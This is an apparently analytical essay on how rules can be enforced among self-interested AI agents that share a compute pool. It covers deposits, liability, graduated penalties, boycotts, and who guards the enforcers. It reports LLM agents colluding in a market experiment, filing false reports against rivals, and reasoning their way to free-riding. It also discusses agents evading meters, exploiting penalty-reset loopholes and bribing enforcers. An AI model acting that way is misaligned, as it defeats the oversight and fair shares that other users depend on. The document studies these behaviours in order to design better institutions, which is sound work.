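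The scheduler has to keep an agent's deposit until enforcers have checked the agent's usage. If enforcers read the meters every Friday but the scheduler returns deposits on demand, an agent can overrun on Monday and withdraw its money on Tuesday. The deposit also has to grow with the number of copies it covers. Ten copies that each gain 10 at the same time gain 100 in total, so a single deposit of 60 would not deter them even if detection were certain.

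Deposits are hardest on poor agents. An agent with 40 units cannot put up a deposit of 60, so it has to find a backer or stay out. If C is the poorest group, a rule meant to protect its share could keep it from using the pool at all. The designer could let C build up its deposit gradually and limit the size of its jobs until the deposit is complete.

Registration mainly raises *r*. The registry that Arbel and colleagues propose would list each A-corp's owners and the public keys for its tokens. An agent would sign an action with its private key, and whoever dealt with it would check the signature against the registry. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the token to the A-corp's master key and from there to a human owner.

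The law would treat anything an agent did with an A-corp's key as an act of the A-corp. The A-corp could not escape liability by arguing that one of its agents had exceeded its instructions, and enforcers would not need to work out which copy of an agent was guilty. If someone stole the key, though, the A-corp would bear the penalty for what the thief did with it.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that enough agents would register voluntarily. A bank might refuse to deal with an unregistered agent, but a pedestrian cannot choose to encounter only registered AI-driven cars, and people who trade in illegal goods may prefer not to know who is selling. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to register before taking significant actions, and require businesses to check that they have. Registration is easier to enforce in a shared pool, because the scheduler can refuse unsigned jobs.

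If operators are liable, enforcers don't have to identify the individual agent responsible. Since the pool's penalties come out of A's share, enforcers only have to know that one of A's agents ran the job. If that raises *r* to 0.9, *S* only has to exceed 22.2. A also has reason to supervise its agents, and it can retrain them or cut their budgets in ways that outsiders cannot.

This works less well if the operator has little control. Arbel and colleagues compare an AI agent to a shop worker who commits a crime for private reasons. Fining the shop does little to prevent the crime if no reasonable employer could have foreseen it. Operators may also be bankrupt, abroad or hard to find, and an operator that checked every decision its agents made would lose most of the benefit of delegating. Arbel and colleagues would normally limit an owner's liability to the money invested in the A-corp. That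 money would then work much like a deposit. Courts could demand more from owners who gave an A-corp too little capital or used it to hide fraud.

The law has not settled whether deployers of AI agents should be strictly liable, meaning that they would pay for harm even if they had been careful. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) warns that strict liability could discourage people from using agents unless they had some way to manage and insure the risk. It also points out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. The paper reports that California sued the OpenAI Foundation in November 2026 over alleged cyberattacks, including the July intrusion into Hugging Face. That case concerns whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, so it may not settle what a careful operator should owe.

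### A market policed by a program

Pierucci and colleagues ran their experiment in a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms could each make up to 100 units a round, divided between two products. They could not message each other, but they saw the results of up to thirty earlier rounds and kept notes on their plans. If one firm made only the first product and its rival made only the second, each would have a monopoly and could earn more.

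The team compared three regimes. In the first, firms simply tried to maximise profit. In the second, their prompts also prohibited them from coordinating output, dividing up the products or restricting supply, and warned that someone might be monitoring them. In the third, a program enforced a public list of offences and penalties. The team ran each of six pairings of three models 15 times under each regime, for a total of 90 runs per regime.

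The program looked for four warning signs:

- both firms changed their output in the same direction at the same time
- their outputs stayed unusually similar for several rounds
- one firm dominated a product
- one firm concentrated on a single product

A firm that triggered the program got a warning first. If the signs persisted, it faced fines of 35, 75 and then 100 per cent of the round's profit, with a minimum of $200. The last resort was suspension, which forced the firm's production to zero for several rounds.

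The team graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion), based on how far the firms' specialisation and market shares departed from the equilibrium that independent, profit-maximising firms would reach. A run counted as severe if, for example, a firm's specialisation exceeded its equilibrium level by more than 150 per cent.

| | No governance | Written prohibition | Program with penalties |
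|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Strong or severe collusion | 71.1 per cent | 68.9 per cent | 24.4 per cent |
| Severe collusion | 50.0 per cent | 44.4 per cent | 5.6 per cent |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written prohibition had no reliable effect. The mean tier fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with two copies of Grok-4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two copies of GPT-5 Mini. The program lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. Since runs with the same models are not fully independent, the team also ran a test that counted each pairing as a single observation. It gave a p-value of 0.031, the lowest this test can give with six pairings.

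The threat of penalties alone did not keep the firms from coordinating. Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and suspended firms 12 times. It acted in 81 runs, and the first penalty in those runs took effect around the fifth round. It also blocked 244 suspensions because the signs of coordination had not lasted long enough. Many firms apparently started to divide the market and changed course only after the program responded.

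The deterrence condition may explain why the fines had to rise. For example, collusion might increase a firm's profit in a round from $1,000 to $1,400. If detection were certain, a fine of 35 per cent would take $490, more than the extra $400. But if the program detected collusion only half the time, the expected fine would be $245, and collusion would be profitable. At the 100 per cent rate, the expected fine would be $700, again more than the extra $400.

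It is less clear how much the experiment shows about competition. Two of the program's four signs were the same measures of specialisation and market share that the team used to grade the runs. The program also advised firms to "diversify across commodities", and a firm could follow this advice and get a better grade without competing any harder. The fall in profits suggests that competition increased, but the fines may account for part of the fall. The team could have separated the effects of the fines and the advice by adding runs with the same notices but no fines.

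A fixed program did all the enforcing, not agents with interests of their own. It used no LLM and applied thresholds that the team had chosen in advance. Bribes, the risk of revenge and the effort of imposing a fine therefore could not affect enforcement.

### What lasting human institutions do

People have kept enforcing rules on one another for generations, often without a state to do it for them. Elinor Ostrom studied communities that shared forests, fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals. Her book *Governing the Commons* (1990) sets out eight design principles that characterised the institutions that lasted. Under two of these principles, monitors are users of the resource or answer to its users, and penalties are graduated according to the seriousness and circumstances of the offence.

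Monitoring can take little effort if the people with the most to lose are already in a position to watch. In some irrigation systems, farmers take turns drawing water, and a farmer waiting for a turn has good reason to notice if the previous one takes too long. A designer could arrange the pool in the same way, so that C's next job starts on the machine where A's is due to finish. C's agent would then discover an overrun without a special inspection, though reporting it and punishing A might still burden C.

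Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, analysed 91 studies that had explicitly or implicitly evaluated Ostrom's design principles. They found that the evidence supported the principles well, but they suggested splitting the first, second and fourth in two, which makes eleven in all (Resilience Alliance, *Revisiting Ostrom’s Design principles for community-based Natural Resource Management*).

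The fourth principle covers monitoring, and the new version separates monitoring the users from monitoring the resource. This distinction is useful for software. Suppose the meters show groups A, B and C within their shares, but everyone's jobs run slower than they should. An agent may have found a way around the meters. A designer who checked only each group's recorded use would miss the violation. Measuring the pool's spare capacity as well would give the designer a reason to look for it.

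Ninety-one studies are substantial evidence, but they cannot show that a community lasted because it followed the principles. Communities whose members already trust one another may find it easier both to monitor and to survive. The human users also couldn't copy themselves, and they usually had to go on living beside the people they had cheated.

Jeremy Pitt, Julia Schaumeier and Alexander Artikis (2012) adapted the principles for software agents in *Axiomatization of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organizing Institutions*. They expressed the principles in the event calculus, a logic for working out what is true at each moment from a record of past events. From a log of allocations and withdrawals, for example, a program can work out that an agent took more than its allocation, how many times it has done so, and which penalty applies. They also formalised appeals, which can reduce an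 agent's penalty.

In their simulations, the principles helped institutions last longer and keep their members. The researchers also found that a designer has to weigh the resources needed to run such an institution against how its members are likely to behave, since constant monitoring is wasteful if almost everyone obeys. Their simulated agents followed programmed behaviour, but LLM agents may look for loopholes that such simple agents would never find.

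### Why penalties start small

Graduated penalties seem to conflict with the deterrence condition. If *S* must exceed 50, a warning will not stop an agent that intends to break the law once. It will not stop a repeat offender immediately either, because at *p* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.4, an agent that breaks the law every day will commit five violations on average before it gets a warning, and will have gained 50.

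One reason to start with a warning and increase the penalty for repeated violations is that both enforcers and agents make mistakes. A job may overrun because of a bug, or a meter may give a false reading. A warning does little harm to an innocent agent and tells a careless one to fix the problem. If the overruns continue, they are less likely to be accidental, and the enforcers can justify a heavier penalty. Ostrom also argued that a large fine on someone who broke a rule once, under unusual pressure, could make that person resentful and less willing to obey later.

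Small penalties also leave room for larger ones. If an agent loses all 40 of its units for a brief overrun, it has nothing more to lose by draining the whole pool. To deter it from going that far, the designer has to leave it with some of the 40 units after a brief overrun.

Heavy fines can make the laws less stable. When c is 0.40, B and C get 0.60 of the pool under the present laws and could seize exactly 0.60 by overturning them. If they expect to lose 0.01 to fines, they do better by overturning the laws. The designer therefore has to subtract the penalties a coalition's members expect to pay, including mistaken ones, when calculating what the laws give that coalition.

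Escalating penalties work only on agents that keep the same identity. If an agent can change its name after every warning, it will never reach the first fine. The designer can make newcomers pay a larger deposit or start with fewer permissions. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to treat unfamiliar agents similarly, giving them narrow, temporary permissions and extending those permissions as trust grows. This makes a good record valuable, so an agent loses something if it abandons its name.

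Starting with small penalties is a poor choice if a single violation, such as deleting the ledger, can do great damage. The designer should block such actions instead.

### How an offender regains its standing

Penalties have to fall when offenders' behaviour improves, so that they have a reason to start obeying again. If an agent has reached the highest fine and will pay it every day whatever it does, the fine no longer deters it, because obeying the law would not reduce what it pays.

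In the market experiment, warnings and suspensions expired after a set time. A fined firm could also earn a credit by behaving better for two rounds in a row, and use it to lower its fine by one level. A firm that had recovered was then on probation for a short time, and any new concern during that time would put it back under review. The program granted only 30 credits, and firms used 24 of them, so credits can explain at most a small part of the fall in collusion.

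Recovery can also be too easy. If a warning expires, an agent can break the law, wait for its record to clear and do it again. In one run, a firm was under review from the fifth round until the eleventh, so an agent repeating this cycle might gain 10 every seven rounds without paying a fine. Pierucci and colleagues list cycles like this among the loopholes that designers should test for. A designer could close this loophole by restoring an agent's permissions quickly but keeping its record for longer, so that another violation within a few months would bring a fine rather than a second warning.

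Requiring the violator to return what it took also makes sense. If A took 10 units of C's computing time, A could give C 10 units from its next share before regaining its full permissions. This would compensate C, whereas a fine that goes to the scheduler would not. The penalty is still needed, because an agent that only had to return what it was caught taking would still gain from undetected violations.

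An agent that did nothing wrong should not have to earn its standing back. It needs an appeal that can cancel the penalty and correct the record. Appeals can also strengthen deterrence. If they reduced an innocent agent's chance of being penalised from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and guilty agents rarely won their appeals, *S* would have to exceed only about 53 rather than 67.

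## Getting agents to enforce together

The deterrence condition assumes that a detected violation will be punished. But everyone benefits if A obeys, whoever does the punishing, so each enforcer would rather leave the work to the others. If they all do so, becoming second-order free-riders, A goes unpunished, however large the fine.

### A boycott that needs six agents

Suppose ten agents buy data from a supplier that has broken the law. Each can join a boycott at a cost of 1. If at least six join, the supplier gives in and all ten agents gain 3, including those that kept buying. If fewer join, the supplier carries on and each boycotter loses 1.

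| How many of the other nine join | Agent gets by joining | Agent gets by staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | −1 | 0 |
| Exactly 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 or more | 2 | 3 |

Nobody joining is an equilibrium, because an agent that joined alone would lose 1. All ten would be better off if they all joined, since each would get 2. But everyone joining is not an equilibrium, because any one agent could drop out, let the other nine win and get 3.

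It is also an equilibrium for exactly six agents to join. Each of the six gets 2 and would get 0 by leaving, while the other four get 3 and would get 2 by joining. There are 210 ways to choose the six, and every agent would prefer to be one of the four who stay out.

Without some way to choose which agents join, the boycott may never start. An agent gains by joining only if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that exactly five others will join. If the other nine decide independently and are all equally likely to join, that chance is never above 26 per cent, so the agent stays out.

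A designer could publish a different roster of six agents for each boycott. Each agent on the roster would know that the boycott would fail without it. However, one crashed agent would ruin the boycott. If the designer added a seventh as a reserve, each of the seven could skip the boycott and expect the other six to carry it out.

### Punishing those who stay out

Now suppose that every agent that stays out loses 2. If the other nine join, an agent gets 2 by joining and 3 − 2 = 1 by staying out, so all ten joining is an equilibrium.

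Someone has to take the 2 units away, though. If the agents must do it themselves and lose something by doing so, they face the same temptation as before. And if nobody joined the boycott, probably nobody will punish the others for staying out, so everyone staying out can remain an equilibrium.

In *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), the political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed metanorms, under which agents punish those who see a violation and fail to punish it. In his simulation, each of 20 agents had four chances per generation to cheat. An agent that cheated gained 3 points, and each of the others lost 1. An agent that saw the cheating could give up 2 points to make the cheat lose 9. Agents differed in how boldly they cheated and how readily they punished, and those with higher scores left more offspring.

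At first, enough agents punished cheating to make it unprofitable, so boldness fell. But agents that obeyed and left punishment to others scored higher than the punishers, so the readiness to punish fell too, and cheating could return. After 100 generations, only one of five runs had even a partial norm against cheating. Axelrod then let agents punish anyone who had ignored cheating, again losing 2 points to take away 9, and all five runs ended with a strong norm.

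Five runs of 100 generations are not much evidence, and in much longer runs the norm can collapse even with metanorms. Axelrod also used a single level of vengefulness for both kinds of punishment in each agent, and suspected that this link was necessary. *The evolution of metanorms*, which replicated and extended his model, broadly supported his results but found that the link wasn't needed. It also found that metanorms failed between groups of unequal power unless the agents had a more elaborate system of sanctions. The same failure could happen in the pool, where C may be as reluctant to punish A for inaction as for theft.

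Software can shorten the chain of punishers. Deciding whether the supplier broke the law may require judgement, but a log is enough to check whether an agent stopped buying from the supplier. The scheduler could deduct 2 units from any agent on the roster that kept buying, so no other agent would have to punish it.

A penalty for staying out can also keep bad laws in force. Suppose the boycott is aimed at an honest supplier, and each agent loses 1 if it succeeds instead of gaining 3. If the other nine join, an agent loses 2 by joining and 3 by staying out. All ten will therefore join, even though the boycott harms them. They would do better to abandon it together, so a law that requires such boycotts can be self-enforcing without being stable.

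### A public body that classifies acts

In the boycott example, everyone agrees that the supplier broke the law. In *What is Law?* (2012), Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Barry Weingast, a political scientist, start from the harder case in which agents have their own ideas about what counts as a wrong. They wanted to know whether law could work without police, as it largely did in medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California.

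Their model has one seller and two buyers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A and B each buy a service from the same supplier every day. Each buyer pays 6 in advance for a service worth 10 to them, and the supplier spends 3 to provide it. Occasionally the supplier can save the 3 by cutting a corner, which makes the service worthless to one of the buyers. If only that buyer stays away the next day, the supplier loses a profit of 3 a day later, which is no worse than what it saved. If both buyers stay away, it loses 6, so only a joint boycott deters it.

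A and B therefore have to boycott the supplier for the same acts. A might regard a late delivery as cheating, while B, which keeps large stocks, might not care. If each decides privately what counts as cheating, B can't tell when A wants its help, and the supplier can't tell what to avoid.

Hadfield and Weingast add a classification body, a court or similar source that publicly declares which acts count as violations. It cannot punish anyone. Its job is to give A, B and the supplier the same answer about every act, and to explain enough of its reasoning for them to predict the next answer. Village elders or a merchants' guild could do this as well as a supreme court.

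This tells B when to boycott, but B still needs a reason to do it when the victim is A. Boycotting costs B a day's profit and does not undo A's loss. Hadfield and Weingast answer that B boycotts to keep its own protection. If B keeps buying, A and the supplier will conclude that the laws no longer serve B well enough for it to enforce them. A will then see no point in boycotting alone, and the supplier will be free to cheat both of them from then on.

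Whether this is worth it depends on how often the body agrees with B. Suppose that without deterrence the supplier would cheat B on 10 per cent of days. B's average daily profit would then be 0.9 × 10 − 6 = 3, which is what a day's boycott costs it. Let *m* be the share of the acts B considers wrongful that the body also classifies as violations. Deterrence prevents that share of B's losses, which saves B 0.1 × 10 × *m*, or *m* units a day. If B values each day at 80 per cent of the day before, the savings on all future days are worth 4*m* today. B will boycott if

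4*m* ≥ 3, which means *m* ≥ 0.75.

The required share changes with B's circumstances.

| B's situation | Cost of a day's boycott | Value of protection if the body upheld every complaint | Share the body must uphold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | 4 | 75 per cent |
| B values each day at 90 per cent of the day before | 3 | 9 | 33 per cent |
| The supplier would cheat B on 20 per cent of days | 2 | 8 | 25 per cent |
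| The supplier would cheat B on 5 per cent of days | 3.5 | 2 | B never boycotts |

These figures apply when B is sure that A will boycott. If B thinks A may not, B's own boycott is worth less, and the body has to uphold more of B's complaints to keep B involved.

### Enforcing laws that an agent dislikes

In the starting case, B can disagree with the body about a quarter of its complaints and still enforce every ruling. B will even boycott over an act against A that it considers harmless. So A and B can enforce the same laws even though each would prefer different ones.

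The model also shows how much agents can dislike the laws before enforcement fails. Suppose B considers 20 kinds of act wrongful, all equally common and equally harmful, and the laws prohibit 16 of them. Then *m* is 0.80 and B takes part in boycotts. If the designer repeals two of those prohibitions to please A, *m* falls to 0.70 and B stops boycotting. A then loses its protection too, even against acts that both of them want to prevent.

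A law that B merely finds pointless does less damage. It leaves *m* unchanged, and B loses something only when the supplier breaks the law and B has to boycott. A designer who needs to make concessions should therefore be more reluctant to repeal a law that a group relies on than to add one that the group finds pointless.

The laws have to satisfy only those whose help is needed to enforce them. Hadfield and Weingast point out that if two members of an elite can deter the seller by themselves, the laws don't have to cover wrongs against a peasant. Likewise, if A and B can enforce the laws without C, nothing in this model makes the laws serve C, so C needs some other protection.

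The last row of the table suggests that a group others rarely cheat, perhaps because it can defend itself, gains little from general enforcement. If the boycott needs that group, the designer has to make joining less burdensome or pay the group to take part.

Hadfield and Weingast derive several features of a good classification body from this reasoning. Its rules have to be general and stable, or agents can't predict whether it will uphold their complaints. It needs one final arbiter, because if two courts disagreed, A might follow one and B the other. It should reason impersonally, so that anyone who applies its method gets the same result. And it should hear new arguments, so that a group with an unusual complaint has a way to get it recognised. Philosophers such as Lon Fuller had listed similar features as part of what makes something law, whereas here they are needed to keep self-interested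 enforcers involved.

The proof shows that such an equilibrium can exist, but not that agents will find it. The equilibrium is also fragile, because a single missed boycott ends all cooperation. Software agents crash and lose messages, so a designer would want them to keep cooperating after a few missed boycotts. Hadfield and Weingast expect that some tolerance is possible, but they didn't prove it. They also suspect that cooperation would break down if agents often disagreed about what the body had decided.

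### Pointless laws as evidence of enforcement

Under this theory, each agent needs to know whether the others would still enforce the laws. When violations are rare, agents have few chances to find out. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, argue that "silly rules" can help. A silly rule, such as a dress code, is one that gives nobody else a direct material benefit when someone follows it.

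One example comes from the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men smoke the feathers of their arrows, which seems to do nothing for the arrows, and use only dark feathers. Other villagers mock the one man who makes extra-long arrows with bright feathers, and he does not socialise with them. Anyone who sees people enforce a rule about feathers has some evidence that they would also enforce a rule about theft.

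Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea by simulating groups of 100 agents. In each interaction, an outsider has a chance to break a rule at the expense of one agent while another looks on. Some agents always punish violations when they are the bystander, and others never do. The outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. Under an important rule, the potential victim gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if it doesn't. Under a silly rule, the potential victim gets nothing either way. Punishers give up a small amount of their payoff in every interaction to signal that they punish. An agent can leave the group permanently, and should if it becomes convinced that fewer than half of the others are punishers.

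In the first test, 60 per cent of agents were punishers, and every agent was as confident of this as if it had observed 50 bystanders. Silly rules then had only drawbacks, and groups with more silly rules lost more members.

Agents in the second test also started with an estimate of 60 per cent, but were as unsure of it as if they had observed only two bystanders. One meeting with a non-punisher would cut such an agent's estimate to 40 per cent, but a confident agent's only to 59. Many agents therefore left groups worth staying in. Silly rules reduced this loss, provided that signalling was only a small burden, because agents could learn about one another without risking anything important. When nine interactions in ten involved silly rules, about three quarters of the groups survived for 250 time steps, with around 50 members on average. With fewer silly rules, even the surviving groups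 lost most of their members.

In the third test, only 40 per cent of agents were punishers, so the agents were better off leaving. Groups with many silly rules collapsed faster. The rules helped agents discover sooner whether enforcement was still working, but didn't make it stronger.

In the shared pool, the law might require every job to carry a label in a certain format, and enforcers would reject jobs without one. Agents would see enforcement many times a day, and it would take almost no effort. But the simulation assumes that an agent that punishes one violation will punish them all. A real enforcer might reject badly labelled jobs all day and still do nothing when A steals computing time, because punishing A is more dangerous. Seeing the label rule enforced would then make everyone wrongly confident that theft would be punished too.

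*Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extended the idea to agents that start with no knowledge and learn by trial and error. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published this work in 2022 as *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. The agents gathered berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison acted slowly, so agents had trouble connecting the harm with the berry. They were better at learning to avoid the berry when eating it was taboo, because other agents punished them immediately.

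When Köster and colleagues then added a taboo on a harmless berry, the agents earned more overall. The second taboo gave them more practice at punishing, so they became competent enforcers sooner, and the others then learned to obey. But the experimenters rewarded agents directly for punishing the right targets. The experiment is therefore evidence about how agents learn to enforce rules, but it doesn't show why they would do so if enforcement reduced their own reward.

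### Agents that can read an institution

Hadfield has since turned this work into a research programme. In *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, she, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that training AI agents on a fixed set of laws and values isn't enough, because laws are always incomplete and what people punish changes. Agents need "normative competence", the ability to notice a sanction, work out which behaviour caused it and adjust. They also need classification bodies that they can consult while deciding what to do and that answer at software speed.

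The essay goes further than most work on AI safety by arguing that AI agents should help punish violators. People may refuse to deal with a company that cheats its suppliers, which gives the company a reason to behave. It loses that reason if AI agents take over purchasing and consider only price and quality. An agent should therefore be willing to turn down a good offer from a business that flouts the law.

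Agents may boycott the wrong businesses. In one of the essay's examples, an agent that chooses suppliers for a large retailer might learn that many people on social media accuse a supplier of not paying its taxes, or that a lower court has found the supplier guilty. On Hadfield and Weingast's theory, agents can coordinate on the court's finding, whereas if accusations were enough, any competitor could start a boycott. This is a practical concern because Ye and Steinhardt's agents filed false reports against their rivals when they gained by it.

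Current agents are not very good at learning from sanctions alone. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Gemma-3 4B, join a debate about difficult exam questions with two other LLM agents. Those two enforced a secret rule, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". They replied only "No response." when the newcomer broke the rule and shared their reasoning when it complied, which made its answers more accurate. The researchers chose 48 such rules that no model could have learned in training.

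The newcomer rarely worked out the rule from only a record of its last ten debates, even when a frontier model did the inferring. Wynn and colleagues then added a separate component that rewrote each of the newcomer's messages to fit the community's rules. They tried four designs, one of which compared messages that got replies with messages that didn't. The designs helped a great deal, but the results varied widely with the type of rule and the model.

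Wynn and colleagues also gave the established agents harmless habits that nobody enforced. The newcomer tended to copy these along with the rule, and the better it followed the rule, the more habits it copied. In one case the rule was to include a certain symbol, and the component inferred that messages also needed a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". The researchers then made copying a burden by limiting messages to 200 words and adding habits such as opening with a sonnet. Young children copy fewer pointless actions when copying becomes a burden, but the LLM agents kept copying and ran out of room. With the strongest model, both accuracy and rule-following fell by more than half.

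The experimenters hid the rule, so the newcomer had to infer it, but a designer has no reason to hide rules. The results are a good argument for a classification body that states what the violation was. They also complicate the case for silly rules, because an agent that can't tell an enforced rule from a habit won't learn much about enforcement from watching pointless rules unless someone tells it which practices are rules.

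### How people share the work of punishing

People often punish violators even when it costs them money. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002) tested this in *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* with 240 students in groups of four. In each round, a student had 20 units and could put some into a common project. Each unit contributed paid 0.4 to every member, so the group received 1.6 but the contributor got back only 0.4. In half of the rounds, students could then pay 1 to take 3 from another member. The groups changed every round so that no two students met twice, so a punisher could not benefit later from the other person's improved behaviour.

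Even so, about 84 per cent of the students punished someone at least once. In about 74 per cent of cases, someone who had contributed more than average punished someone who had contributed less. Contributions rose from round to round when students could punish each other and fell when they could not. Fehr and Gächter thought anger at free-riders was the main motive, and students who read about hypothetical free-riders did report strong anger.

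A designer can't assume that AI agents have an equivalent of anger to motivate them to punish. Hadfield and her co-authors list two other possible motives that depend only on incentives. Punishing may itself be an obligation that others enforce, as in Axelrod's metanorms, or a way to show continued support for the laws, as in Hadfield and Weingast's model.

People may also come to accept an institution that they disliked at first. In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let 84 participants choose between two institutions in each of 30 rounds. Members of both could contribute to a common project, but only one institution let them punish or reward each other. Only about 37 per cent chose that institution at first, but about 93 per cent chose it in the last round. By then its members were contributing almost everything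 they had, while contributions in the other institution had fallen to almost nothing.

Many participants therefore moved to a place where others could punish them, and newcomers generally began to contribute and punish as the existing members did. As contributions rose, punishers had less punishing to do, so their disadvantage shrank. Operators who can move their agents between platforms might make the same choice. But the participants could see what everyone earned in both institutions and could move for free. Groups that share the only available pool cannot compare institutions so easily.

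*Punish and Voice* compared groups whose members could punish, send messages about how people ought to behave, or do both. Punishment raised cooperation more when it came with a message about the norm. This fits the theory that a penalty works better when its target knows the reason for it.

### Pledging first, or paying in advance

Two mathematical models suggest how enforcers can avoid having to act alone. Both have populations in which successful strategies spread, rather than human participants.

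*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (2010), by Robert Boyd, Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles, models individuals who can signal that they are willing to punish, and who then punish only if enough others have signalled too. Each punisher loses less as more join in. In earlier models, a few punishers among many free-riders would lose heavily by punishing and die out. Here, they lose only what it takes to signal until there are enough of them to succeed. Punishers can therefore spread from small numbers, although they usually end up alongside some individuals who never punish.

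The ten agents could use the same idea. Suppose each can make a binding pledge without losing anything, and the boycott goes ahead only if at least six pledge. No agent can then lose 1 in a failed boycott. There is now an equilibrium in which each agent independently pledges about 61 per cent of the time, and the boycott goes ahead about 65 per cent of the time. Without pledges, agents deciding independently in this way would never join. Even with pledges, agents still have some reason to leave the work to others.

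*Social Learning Promotes Institutions for Governing the Commons*, by Karl Sigmund, Hannelore De Silva, Arne Traulsen and Christoph Hauert (2010), compares two ways to pay for punishment. Under peer punishment, individuals pay to punish each violator they find. Under pool punishment, they pay into a fund before anyone can break the rules, much as taxpayers pay for a police force.

Peer punishment takes fewer resources than a punishment fund, because it uses almost none when everyone obeys. But then no one can tell who would be willing to punish, so second-order free-riders, who obey but leave punishment to others, can multiply unnoticed until too few punishers are left to stop a violation. With a fund, anyone can immediately see who has not paid. In Sigmund and colleagues' model, peer punishers do better if nobody punishes second-order free-riders, and pool punishers, who pay into the fund,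 do better if the penalties apply to them as well. The researchers describe this as trading efficiency for stability.

Pool punishment should suit a population whose resources pass through one ledger. If the scheduler takes 1 unit a day from each group before it hands out the shares, no group can avoid contributing to enforcement. The scheduler would still have to compensate someone for enforcing the laws, and specialised enforcers can abuse their position.

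### LLM agents in the same games

Researchers have begun to run these games with LLM agents, and the results differ in some ways from those with humans. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, adapted the experiment in which participants choose between institutions with and without sanctions. Some models cooperated throughout, some wavered, some cooperated less over time, and some followed a fixed strategy whatever happened.

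The most striking difference was between ordinary models and reasoning models, which are trained to reason at length before answering. According to the summary in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), ordinary models contributed between 69 and 94 per cent, while OpenAI's o1 and o3 series contributed between 27 and 63 per cent. The reasoning models often worked out explicitly that free-riding would benefit them.

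This weakens the hope that smarter agents will enforce laws out of public spirit. Laws that make enforcement worthwhile for the agents may still work, since an agent that can calculate the benefit of free-riding can also calculate how much a penalty would hurt it. The models are also old. Current reasoning models are far more capable and may have been trained differently, so the percentages are weak evidence about agents in 2026.

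*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) repeated a human experiment that had versions with and without punishment. The option to punish slightly reduced the LLM agents' contributions, whatever the size of the model. Agents that contributed more received more punishment, roughly the reverse of what Fehr and Gächter found. Some people also punish generous contributors, and in a few of the cities that Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter compared in 2008, they did so often enough to undermine cooperation.

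The LLM agents did not seem to be taking revenge. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12. This may only mean that the agents largely ignored what had happened to them, in which case penalties could not teach them to behave differently.

In the experiment, agents could punish one another, but no classification body told them whom to punish. A designer could add one and compare agents that choose their own targets with agents that may punish only those the body has named. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) provides a version of the game that could be a starting point, since it lets the experimenter vary how much agents see of one another's punishments. If agents still punished generous agents after a public ruling against someone else, it would be better to let them report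 violations and have the scheduler apply the penalties.

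## Keeping the enforcers within the law

If the scheduler pays specialised enforcers from a common fund, no group has to volunteer for the work. But those enforcers have powers other agents lack. An enforcer that can suspend A for stealing can also suspend A for no reason, or keep quiet in return for a share of what A steals. The designer can have many enforcers check one another, or rely on one too strong for anyone to resist. Either way, the designer needs some reason to expect the enforcers to obey the law themselves.

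### Who guards the guardians

The economist Leonid Hurwicz devoted his Nobel Prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), to this problem. He starts from the Roman poet Juvenal, who doubted that a husband could trust the guards he set over his wife. A second set of guards could watch the first, but someone would then have to watch the second.

Hurwicz argues that a Nash equilibrium can need enforcement, contrary to a common claim, because players who can't gain by deviating alone within the rules might gain by breaking them. His "true game" includes every illegal move the players could make as well as the legal ones. In the pool, A got 40 by keeping the law and 36 by taking more. Now suppose A can pay the enforcer that reads its meter 3 units to ignore the extra job. A then gets 46 − 3 = 43 and the enforcer gains 3, so compliance is no longer an equilibrium once the designer's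 table includes bribery.

The designer could add an auditor to check the meter reader, but A could bribe the auditor as well. A longer chain of auditors does not help, because nobody checks the last one and it may accept a very small bribe. The auditor it was supposed to check then has nothing to fear either, and so on down to the meter reader.

Hurwicz thought that human societies often do better than this, though he offered only everyday observation as evidence. Some penalties need no guard, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. This is close to regimentation. Some guardians also sympathise with the rules and would refuse a bribe. Hurwicz calls them "intervenors" if they have enough power or standing to discourage corruption below them. One intervenor at the top of the chain may be enough, because each auditor below then has someone to fear.

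He adds that elections can help even where no such people exist. Citizens whom a law protects have a reason to vote out officials who fail to enforce it, so the officials at the top of the chain answer to the citizens at the bottom. A designer could let A, B and C vote on replacing the enforcers. But if two votes were enough, A and B could choose enforcers that ignored thefts from C.

Hurwicz's definition of successful enforcement also doesn't require obedience to be the best choice whatever others do. If everyone else is breaking the law, even a normally law-abiding player may not gain by obeying it. This could be true of an honest enforcer among corrupt ones, who may punish it for reporting them. Honesty and corruption can therefore both be equilibria among the same enforcers, and it matters which one the population starts in.

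### Specialists and the community

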